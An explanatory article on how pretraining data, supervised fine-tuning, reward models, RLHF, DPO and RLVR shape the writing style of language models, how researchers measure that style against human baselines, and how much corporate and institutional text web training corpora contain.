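# How reward-model training and training corpora shape the writing style of language models

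## How a language model acquires a way of writing

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their prose has become recognisable because certain words, sentence structures and layouts appear in it far more often than in human writing. These habits come mostly from training, which happens in stages that differ in the text they use and the kind of writing they encourage.

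### What counts as style

Style covers word choice, sentence patterns, formatting, length, tone, and the amount of variation from one text to the next. A single answer displays all of these except variation, which shows up only when someone lays many answers side by side. Take an invented notice from a public library:

> From March the library will close on Mondays. The roof leaks and we need the money to fix it. You can still drop books through the slot by the door.

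And the same notice in another style:

Starting in March, the library will be closed on Mondays. The savings will help pay for essential roof repairs. You can still return books at any time through the drop slot.

Both notices cover Mondays, the roof and the slot. The longer one adds bold labels, a list, an unnecessary contrast and a brighter tone. If every notice on the board opened with a bold "Important update", the board would also lack variation. The rewriting also changes the content slightly, because "anytime" is a new claim. The plain notice doesn't specify whether the slot stays open at night.

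### The stages of training

Pretraining uses far more text than any other stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web crawls and academic PDFs. The model learns to predict the next token in this text, and the result is a base model, which can continue a text in many styles but has no settled style of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by one of the Olmo researchers, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. The output contains the right fact, but it isn't shaped as an answer and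 doesn't stop where an answer would.

Base models are trained on more than the raw web, however. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, in a stage called "midtraining", and deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. The model had therefore been trained on some assistant-like prose before post-training began.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with example answers. The learning task is still next-token prediction, but every example is now an assistant's reply, so the model's default narrows to the format, register and usual length of those replies. Who wrote the examples matters a good deal. According to Lambert, in *Training Overview*, a chapter of the same textbook, the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written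 by people. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model family, used about a million, mostly written by other models such as GPT-4o, so the new model learned largely by imitating machine-written prose. Habits from this stage can last. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed behaviours that Tülu 3 had picked up from its SFT data and found that later stages generally did not remove them, but sometimes strengthened and sometimes suppressed them in ways the researchers could not predict.

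Next comes preference data. Raters, who may be people or other models, see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one. Developers can then train a reward model on these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, apply to answers A and B like this:

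P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is sigmoid(1.5), or about 82%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to assign high probability to the answers raters chose. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is −ln(0.82), or about 0.2, and the update is small. If the rater picked B, the penalty is about 1.7, and the update lowers A's score and raises B's.

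The reward model affects prose through the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The input text for this stage is only a set of prompts. The language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point by lowering the reward for any answer to which it now gives a much higher probability than the starting model did. Developers set the weight of this penalty, and the heavier it is, the more of the SFT style remains.

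Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, again compared with the starting model. Lambert's appendix *Beyond "Just Style"* shows how this can change prose, using the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's answers to the question of what RLHF is. After SFT, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain exposition. After DPO, it gave much the same information but opened with a definition and some background, followed by five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. The answer also grew longer, even though this version of DPO includes a correction for length.

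Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right. If the check covers only the answer, the wording does not affect the reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) formalises the contrast with SFT by modelling an SFT run as a series of versions that never get worse at predicting a target body of text, and an RLVR run as a series whose expected reward never falls. Only the target text determines the wording. Many recipes also omit the penalty that would keep the model close to its old prose, as Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of recent models including GLM-5 and Kimi K3. RLVR can still affect style. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that this stage made the wording of the open Olmo 3 models more uniform on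 nearly all of their 15 tasks.

Few current models go through these stages once and in order. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through a small SFT stage and then large-scale RLVR. It then had a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, selected largely from its own output, and a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with preference rewards. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, then combine their skills by having one final model learn from all of them. Each step that uses model output for training can pass one model's habits to another.

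### Style and content in one number

A preference label records which answer won but not why. In the earlier example, suppose a tidy numbered list accounts for 0.5 of A's 2.0 points. Without the list, A would score 1.5, and its predicted chance of beating B would fall from 82% to 73%. The language model in training receives only the total, so a list worth half a point adds as much to the reward as a corrected error worth half a point, and the list may well be easier to produce. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert offers the intuition that reinforcement learning optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve.

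Style and content are also correlated in ordinary data before any training starts. Longer answers often contain more information, and a writer who knows a subject may organise it better. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore do not rely on correlations. They have a language model rewrite an answer to increase one feature, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest the same. The model then rewrites the result to reverse the change, so that both versions show the effects of rewriting, and the researchers compare the two versions' scores. This method separates style from content better, but still imperfectly. One of their sample answers says that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A reader might prefer it for its length or for the added information about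 how long to exercise.

A preference for style is not necessarily a mistake. Lambert argues in an appendix that style is closely tied to the information itself, and that readers value it in its own right. For example, a numbered list is better than a paragraph for someone in the middle of a repair. So a reward model that scores lists higher may be tracking something readers want. This becomes a problem when the language model writes lists out of habit, whether or not the content has steps.

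### Is RLHF "only style"?

Around 2023, RLHF had a reputation as mere "style transfer" that changed how a base model wrote but added no knowledge. The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023), which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. *LIMA* fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples with varied prompts and answers in one consistent style, and the resulting model followed instructions well.

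Some recent evidence on register fits the hypothesis rather well. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how open models reply to people who write in different varieties of English. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model almost never used features of African American English by default, even with users who wrote in it. When asked to use them, it did so at 57% of the rate in authentic text, so post-training had changed the default but left much of the ability in place.

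Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis object that post-training changes more than presentation. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that reasoning kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, and that models could acquire new knowledge after pretraining. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the shallow part of alignment and add it alone to a base model. That part accounted for much of the effect of alignment, especially on safety and toxicity, but not all of it. Preference training can also improve ability. According to Lambert, Tülu 3's DPO stage improved mathematics and coding along with chat, but the first Qwen report (2023) found that DPO pleased human judges and lowered benchmark scores.

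Part of this dispute is about what "already knows" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the phrase with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model. On open models, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. But getting the best performance out of a base model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, while far shorter programs reached the same level after post-training. Both camps can find support in these results, because the ability was in the base model but reaching it took a lot of information, which post-training supplied.

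None of this work measures prose style as such. The dispute over whether post-training is superficial matters less to the origin of style than it first seems, because both sides accept that post-training changes a model's manner and disagree about how much else it changes. Lambert, who defends RLHF against the charge that it is "just style", is also among the sharper critics of the result. *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, attributes the chatty style of current models almost entirely to post-training. It points out that developers train toward an average user, which flattens quirks, and that people who produce training data often earn a fixed sum per item and so have little reason to spend time on a richer answer. Even if readers value style, this procedure may not find the style they value.

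### What open models make visible

Outsiders usually see only the finished version of a commercial model. A habit in its answers could have come from the web, SFT examples, raters or a reward model, and outsiders can seldom tell which from the answers alone. Open releases such as *Tulu 3* (2024) and Olmo 3 include the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage. Researchers can give consecutive checkpoints the same prompts and see where a habit appears.

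Kou and colleagues compared checkpoints from successive training stages in ten open lineages. One of their measures is how far replies pick up a user's British spelling, where 0 means that replies to British and American versions of a request do not differ and 1 means that they differ as much as the requests do. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO, and 0.060 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each caused about half of the drop and RLVR had almost no effect, which a comparison of only the base and finished models would not have shown.

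Even so, the effect of a training stage can depend on its data as well as its method. Karouzos and colleagues compared two branches of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Think and Instruct. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but Think trained on reasoning traces from two teacher models, while Instruct trained on material from a wider range of sources. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

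| Change in variety of meaning, as % of the base model's | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think results alone would suggest that SFT caused the loss of variety, while the Instruct results make DPO look much more important. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, but it is enough to show that no single method is responsible in every case. A third branch, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the variety.

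It is harder to say how far these results apply to commercial models, because the open models are mostly smaller, their SFT data often includes text from commercial models, and the leading companies run more rounds of training than they publicly describe. Kou and colleagues also tested five deployed chatbots, which scored between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling and at most 0.053 for informal register. The low informality scores resemble those of finished open models, but nobody outside the companies can tell which training stage produced them without access to earlier checkpoints.

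## How the style of model-written text is measured

To show that a model overuses a word, a type of clause or a kind of contrast, researchers need human writing to compare it with. A poor choice of human writing can make the result misleading, whatever statistic they use. British spelling is unusually easy to measure because "colour" and "color" mean the same thing and a program can count both, but most of what readers notice in model prose has no interchangeable alternative to count.

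### Counting words

Word counts become comparable as rates, usually occurrences per million words. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives a ratio, and subtracting the human rate gives a gap. The two can pick out quite different words. In this invented example, the human baseline has 10 million words and the model sample has 1,000 answers of 500 words each:

| Word | Human baseline | Model sample | Ratio | Gap |
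|---|---|---|---|---|
| burnished | 2 uses (0.2 per million) | 6 uses (12 per million) | 60 | 11.8 per million |
| crucial | 400 uses (40 per million) | 100 uses (200 per million) | 5 | 160 per million |

"Burnished" has the higher ratio, but it appears in at most six of the thousand answers, and a reader would probably notice "crucial" far sooner. The ratio of 60 is also fragile because it depends on only two uses in the baseline. With four uses it would be 30, with one it would be 120, and with none it would be undefined. If four of the model's six uses came from a single answer about polishing brass, at most three answers would contain the word.

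*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a similar case in real data. The name "Deborah" appeared at 52 times the human rate in text from Llama 3 8B, a small open base model, and a single document repeated it 308 times.

The best-known word count comes from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and indexed by PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Kobak and colleagues counted how many abstracts contained each word, so repetition within one abstract added nothing. They excluded words found in fewer than about one abstract in 10,000 and added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

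Their baseline is a trend. For each word, they took its frequency in 2021 and 2022, the last years before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and extended the line to 2024:

expected 2024 = 2022 frequency + 2 × (2022 frequency − 2021 frequency)

If a word appeared in 3.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 3.2% in 2022, its expected frequency in 2024 is 3.6%. If it actually appeared in 7.2%, the ratio of observed to expected frequency would be 2 and the gap would be 3.6 percentage points. For words that were becoming less common, the formula uses the 2022 frequency as the expected one, which makes the estimates of excess cautious.

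"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. Common words had the largest gaps between the actual and expected share of abstracts, led by "potential" at 5.2 percentage points. Vocabulary also shifts for ordinary reasons, and the same method also flags "ebola" in 2015 and "zika" in 2017. The researchers therefore sorted the excess words into content words and style words without seeing which year each came from. The excess words of 2021 were almost all content words about the pandemic, while the larger surge of 2024 was almost all style words, which a new disease or research topic would not explain. There were 379 of these style words, and two-thirds were verbs.

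Kobak and colleagues also used the gaps to estimate how many abstracts were written with a language model's help. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and models are the reason, then at least 5.2% of abstracts had such help. Combining many marker words raised the minimum to 13.5% for 2024. A follow-up paper, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), explains why the gaps underestimate this share. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in the paper's collection, 17 points above the expected 33%. But a model can add "these" only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it, so the minimum share is 17/67, or 25%. With larger sets of marker words, the same correction gives 31% for abstracts from 2024 and 89% for full papers from December 2025.

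Both studies measure the text of published papers, which authors may have edited heavily. They cannot show which model an author used or which stage of training led that model to use "delves".

### Counting grammar

Grammatical features are harder to count than words but less tied to a topic. Reinhart and colleagues used 66 features from the linguist Douglas Biber, including passives without a stated agent, hedges, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). They began with 12,000 human texts in six genres, from academic articles to television scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second human passage. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or written too little, 8,290 remained.

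This design holds the topic, genre and length roughly constant, and it gives the model a sample of the style it should match. GPT-4o still used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as humans did, and agentless passives about half as often. The base versions of the open Llama 3 models used most features at close to human rates. The post-trained versions moved away from those rates, partly in the same direction as GPT-4o, and their vocabulary shifted too. The 70-billion-parameter models were no closer to human style than the 8-billion-parameter ones. Only base and finished models were available, so the comparison could not show which stage of post-training was responsible.

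Even a simple count of parts of speech can reveal a change of register. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written by models had 50% fewer pronouns, 33% more adjectives, and 14% more nouns than essays written by people.

Even two passages by the same person differ in style, so a difference between two averages has to be judged against that variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) does this by dividing the model's average shift by the standard error of the differences between consecutive human passages. A shift that looks large in a uniform genre might be unremarkable in one where writers vary a lot.

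### Identifying the author

Another approach is to train a classifier to identify the source of a text. If two models wrote alike, the classifier could only guess between them. Reinhart and colleagues trained one on the 66 grammatical features to identify whether a text came from a human or from one of six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of the model texts as human.

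Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, let a neural network find its own features. They gave the same prompts to five chatbots of late 2024, four of them closed and one, DeepSeek-V3, with public weights. They collected 11,000 answers from each, trained the classifier on 10,000 and tested it on the rest. To find out what the classifier relied on, they repeated the exercise with altered text:

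| Text given to the classifier | Correct answers (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough for the classifier to tell the models apart, and formatting alone works less well. Accuracy stays above 90% even when paraphrasing replaces much of the wording. The classifier must therefore also be using what the models include and how much detail they give, so its accuracy doesn't measure style alone.

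Accuracy also doesn't indicate how large a habit is. A model that began every answer with "Certainly" and otherwise wrote like a good journalist would be perfectly identifiable. Sun and colleagues reached about 50% accuracy from the first token of an answer. Their simpler classifier, which used only single words and pairs of words, was less accurate than the neural one, at 85.5%, but easier to interpret. Its weights linked "certainly" and "overall" to ChatGPT and "according to" to Claude. The neural method also works on base models, though less well.

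### Measuring distance and variety

A style embedding turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts in a similar style lie close together. What counts as similar depends on how developers train the embedding model. A common method is to pull texts by the same author together and push texts by different authors apart. However, the model may learn to recognise authors by topic instead of style, for example if one of them always writes about football. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to train on sets of three texts on similar topics, two of them by the same author, so that topic gives little help in identifying the matching pair. *StyleDistance* (2024) uses artificial examples that keep the meaning the same but change a style feature such as formality.

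*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) uses a demanding test of whether an embedding model separates style from content. The model receives a sentence and two candidates, one with the same style but different content and the other a paraphrase in a different style. A good style embedding places the first candidate closer to the sentence. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a clean separation, and *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that fully separating style from topic may be impossible.

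Researchers can use these coordinates to measure how far a model's texts lie from human texts and how far they lie from each other. A model could match the average of human writing and still write every essay in the same voice. *Narrative Flattening*, a 2026 study of fiction, uses embeddings to measure both distances. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model essays on the same topics, using the average distance between pairs of essays. The two collections were almost equally varied in meaning (0.825 for people and 0.824 for models), but the human essays were much more varied in style (0.348 against 0.089).

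The difference is striking, but its size depends on what the model is meant to resemble. One person's essays would presumably also be more alike than essays by many people. These figures don't show whether a model is more repetitive than an individual, but comparing it with one prolific writer would.

### When a frequent pattern is a tic

All of these measures can show that a pattern is common. A verbal tic is also a pattern that the passage doesn't need. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a critical review, point out that technical terms need repeating, that transitions can make an argument clearer, and that reassurance may suit a personal disclosure. They propose two figures:

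incidence = answers containing the pattern / all answers

unwarranted incidence = answers where at least one use is unnecessary or inappropriate / all answers

Suppose two models each use a "not X but Y" contrast in 60 of 200 answers. A word counter would give both an incidence of 30%. If annotators find an unnecessary contrast in 50 of the first model's answers and 10 of the second's, the incidence of unnecessary contrasts is 25% for the first and 5% for the second.

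The contrast itself is a good test case. Rhetoricians call the wider figure epanorthosis, in which a speaker corrects a statement, often to replace it with something grander, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted such contrasts in English text from three commercial Claude models and in human writing of the same genres:

| Genre | Human rate per 10,000 words | Model rate | Ratio |
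|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Averaging the seven genres equally would give a ratio of about 1.3 and hide both the excess in speeches and the shortage in informal answers. Boggia therefore argues for a separate human baseline for each genre.

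These figures are uncertain. Only the results for oratory and informal answers reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither is significant after correction for the seven tests. The model's rate for informal answers, 1.3 per 10,000 words, comes from 21 passages of a few hundred words each, so it represents roughly one contrast. As with "burnished", a very small count makes the ratio unreliable, but here the small count is the model's.

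The detector also appears to be much less accurate on human text than on model text. Boggia checked an Italian version against 206 passages that two people had annotated. Of the contrasts it flagged, 82% were correct in model text but only 17% in human text, because people mostly use "not" and "but" for ordinary disagreement. Nobody has similarly checked the English version. If its error rates were the same, and ignoring the contrasts it misses, the corrected figures for oratory would be about 27 for models and 2.5 for people, a ratio of 11. For informal answers, they would be about 1.1 and 1.4, which would nearly eliminate the models' shortage.

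Human annotation is difficult too. The two annotators in Boggia's study agreed on only 66% of the candidate passages before they settled their differences. Deciding whether a correction serves a purpose takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues' second figure depends entirely on that judgement.

### Where comparisons go wrong

A mismatched human baseline can produce a difference by itself. Boggia's human speeches include addresses by Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, so part of the gap in oratory may be between nineteenth-century and present-day speech. Baselines also differ by country. Holzwarth and colleagues found their marker words in 95% of 2025 papers, both in Britain and worldwide, but in 2022 the words were already in 91% of British papers, compared with 83% worldwide. A common baseline would therefore suggest that the two groups use language models equally, while comparing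 each group with its own earlier trend gives estimates of 28% for Britain and 68% worldwide.

Measurements of model-written text can vary with the prompt and the genre. Some researchers estimate machine use by generating sample texts and finding the mixture of human and machine vocabulary that would match a real collection. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such estimates for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, 35% and 18%. The estimates differ because the result depends heavily on which models and prompts produced the samples. Results from one genre also may not hold in another. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers typically reached 93–98% accuracy when distinguishing one model's text from human writing, even on a second broad collection of English. Accuracy dropped sharply on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, where classifiers trained on base-model text did no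 better than chance.

Length distorts any measure that asks whether a text contains a pattern at least once, because a longer text has more chances to contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues tested this by cutting random 255-word extracts. The estimate for full papers in December 2025 fell from 89% to 40%, while the estimate for abstracts, which are already about that long, barely moved. Some of the fall is genuine, because an author may use a model for the discussion and write the methods unaided. Rates per thousand words partly correct for length, but they don't help with measures of vocabulary range, which tends to look narrower in longer texts because words repeat.

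The hardest error to avoid now is a human baseline that contains machine text. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words and a model uses it 100 times, so the true ratio is 10. If 30% of the "human" baseline came from the model, the baseline rate would be 37 per million and the measured ratio would fall to 2.7. Human editing does not remove the problem. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised model drafts to sound like themselves, but the results were still closer in style to model text than to what the participants wrote unaided. Detectors only partly help with such mixtures. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) acknowledges that its detector is most sensitive to texts written largely by a model and gives less clear results on hybrids.

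Researchers can avoid contamination by using only texts from before November 2022, but that baseline gets older every year. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people may be picking up words typical of models or deliberately avoiding them, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger. Human style was also changing before chatbots. Wu and colleagues replotted the monthly data behind *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* and found that variation in writing complexity had begun to fall in research preprints before ChatGPT's release, while the sharp drop on Reddit came afterwards.

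## Corporate and institutional writing in web training data

Researchers mostly compare model prose with essays, articles, fiction and speeches, but models learn from a different mix of human writing, a good part of it written by organisations. Corporate and institutional writing is text that an organisation publishes in its own name, such as press releases, product pages, patents, company filings and government pages. It is an obvious candidate for the source of model style, since much of it is polished, impersonal and promotional. Researchers know roughly how much of it some open corpora contain, but far less about how it affects a model's prose.

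### How an organisation's text reaches a corpus

Companies and governments usually want as many readers as possible, so they rarely put their announcements behind a paywall, and crawlers can copy them freely. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages collected since 2008. Developers extract the text, discard pages that fail simple rules (about length or repetition, for instance) and remove duplicates.

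An announcement can enter the archive many times, because news sites, trade magazines and aggregators republish it. Deduplication removes exact copies, but partial copies are harder to catch. Suppose a company issues a 400-word press release, and a trade magazine copies 200 consecutive words of it and adds 300 of its own. A tool that removes only near-identical pages will keep both, and the model will train on the copied passage twice. One way to detect such overlap is to list every sequence of five consecutive words in each text and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. If no sequence repeats within a text, the formula is:

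similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B)

The release has 396 sequences, the magazine's page has 496, and they share 196, so the similarity is 196/√(396 × 496), or 0.44.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this measure, with a threshold of 0.2, to the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. Although CulturaX had already been deduplicated, 3.1 million documents overlapped with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites, so a count based on publisher would have missed the rest.

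Developers can also add a whole collection of institutional documents, such as patents, court opinions or filings, directly to the training data instead of relying on the crawl. The share of such text then depends on the developer's choice rather than on how widely other sites copied it.

### Patents and government pages in C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early audit, counted the text in C4 by website. Google researchers had built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and used it to train the T5 model. The corpus holds 156 billion tokens from 365 million documents. Its largest single source was patents.google.com, and another patent site, patents.com, was in the top ten. US government sites (.gov) supplied a significant portion of the text, and US military sites supplied 33.9 million tokens, only about 0.02% of the corpus.

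Some of the patent text in C4 was machine output, years before ChatGPT. Patent offices often require applications in their own country's language, and Google translates foreign patents into English by machine. More than 10% of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. Dodge and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the translated share, because some applicants supply their own translations. Older patents had also gone through text-recognition software, which misspells some words and drops others.

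C4's cleaning rules may also have increased the share of patents in the corpus. The rules removed lines without final punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. A patent would pass easily because it is long and written in full sentences, while a product catalogue made up of names and prices would not.

A ranking of websites is a poor guide to corporate writing as a whole. Patents rank first partly because one site hosts so many of them, whereas each company posts its press releases on its own site. In a later corpus of 200 billion tokens, about 18,500 sites had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million sites had fewer. To find the corporate writing on these small sites, researchers have to classify individual pages.

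### Sorting pages by format

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified pages from that later corpus. Their system, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or finance, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or product page. Format reflects a page's style, purpose and place of publication.

The researchers drew on existing web directories to propose categories, had the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B label sample pages, and revised the definitions after reviewing its labels. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart. Labelling a whole crawl with such a large model would have taken too much computing power, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to reproduce its labels. They trained the classifier first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model, then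 on 80,000 from the large one. They ran it on the 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that remained from 1.64 trillion after rule-based cleaning and deduplication.

Topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 (0 means no relation). Wettig and colleagues also grouped the pages automatically by the similarity of their embeddings, and the groups followed topic much more closely than format (0.46 against 0.13). Such grouping would put a press release about a cancer drug with other pages about cancer, and would not identify press releases as a kind of writing.

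Organisations write most of the text in five of the 24 formats. The table shows each of these formats' percentage of the corpus before and after two quality filters. FineWeb-Edu favours educational text, and DCLM-fasttext favours text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. With each filter, the researchers kept about the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens.

| Format | What it includes | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
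|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | Descriptions and promotion of products and services, including university courses | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organisational news | Press releases, announcements, blog posts by organisations | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Organisational "about" page | Self-descriptions by companies, universities, agencies and charities | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Customer support | Troubleshooting guides and other help for the general public | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
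| Legal notices | Terms of service, privacy policies, licences | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All five | | 18.0 | 8.9 | 4.1 |

Before filtering, these formats make up about 36 billion tokens. Product pages are the second largest of all formats, behind personal blogs (22.9%) and ahead of news articles (9.0%). Filtering with FineWeb-Edu halves the combined share, mostly by removing product pages, while organisational news and "about" pages keep around four-fifths of their share. Filtering with DCLM-fasttext cuts the total by more than three-quarters and leaves very few press releases. If press releases shape the style of a model trained on data like this, they do so from a small share of the text.

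The total of 18% depends on which pages count as corporate or institutional. A product page may be one person's listing for a second-hand bicycle, and plenty of institutional prose probably sits in other formats. "Knowledge articles" are neutral, objective pages from moderated platforms or reputable sources, so a health agency's page on measles might well count as one. Wettig and colleagues note that organisational "about" pages can look similar. Knowledge articles grow from 3.6% of the corpus to 15.2% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 6.9% after filtering with DCLM-fasttext, so the filters may remove the sales copy but keep a lot of official prose.

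The small classifier reproduces the large model's labels fairly reliably. On the 79% of test pages where the large model was at least 75% confident in a format, the two agreed 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the worst format. The large model's own labels matched only 97% of the time when the researchers reordered the options and examples in its prompt. Errors matter most for rare formats. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of personal-blog text as organisational news, that would add about 0.2 percentage points to organisational news's 3.4% share.

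Developers can also set each format's share of the training data directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. The five formats in the table made up 7.7% of the predicted mixture, with organisational news at 0.6%. A model of about a billion parameters trained on that mixture averaged 53.4% across nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for one trained on the original proportions. Choosing data for benchmark scores reduced corporate writing, much as the filters did. None of these experiments measured how the models wrote.

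### Press releases added directly

BloombergGPT is a well-documented case of a developer deliberately including press releases in a training corpus. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes this commercial model of 50 billion parameters, which the financial data company Bloomberg built for its own use. Slightly more than half of the training corpus came from Bloomberg's archives and the rest from public datasets. The "Press" category consisted of press releases, typically from companies of interest to investors, and held 12.65 million documents and 8.6 billion tokens, or 1.21% of the corpus. Company filings added another 14.5 billion tokens (2.04%), nearly all from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's online database. Together, the two categories were almost as large as the corpus's main copy of Wikipedia, which had 23.7 billion tokens.

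The public half of the corpus added more institutional text. It included the Pile, an open collection drawn from many sources, with 10.8 billion tokens of court opinions, 3.6 billion from the background sections of US patents and 1.5 billion from the European Parliament. It also included C4, which contains many patents too. Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg removed duplicates within each dataset separately, so a press release that appeared in both Bloomberg's archive and C4 could have stayed in the corpus twice.

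Press releases make up 1.21% of Bloomberg's corpus. This is less than the share of organisational news in WebOrganizer's unfiltered corpus, but it wasn't estimated by a classifier. The true share is probably higher, because 42% of Bloomberg's corpus came from its own crawl of financially relevant websites, whose documents the researchers describe as highly varied.

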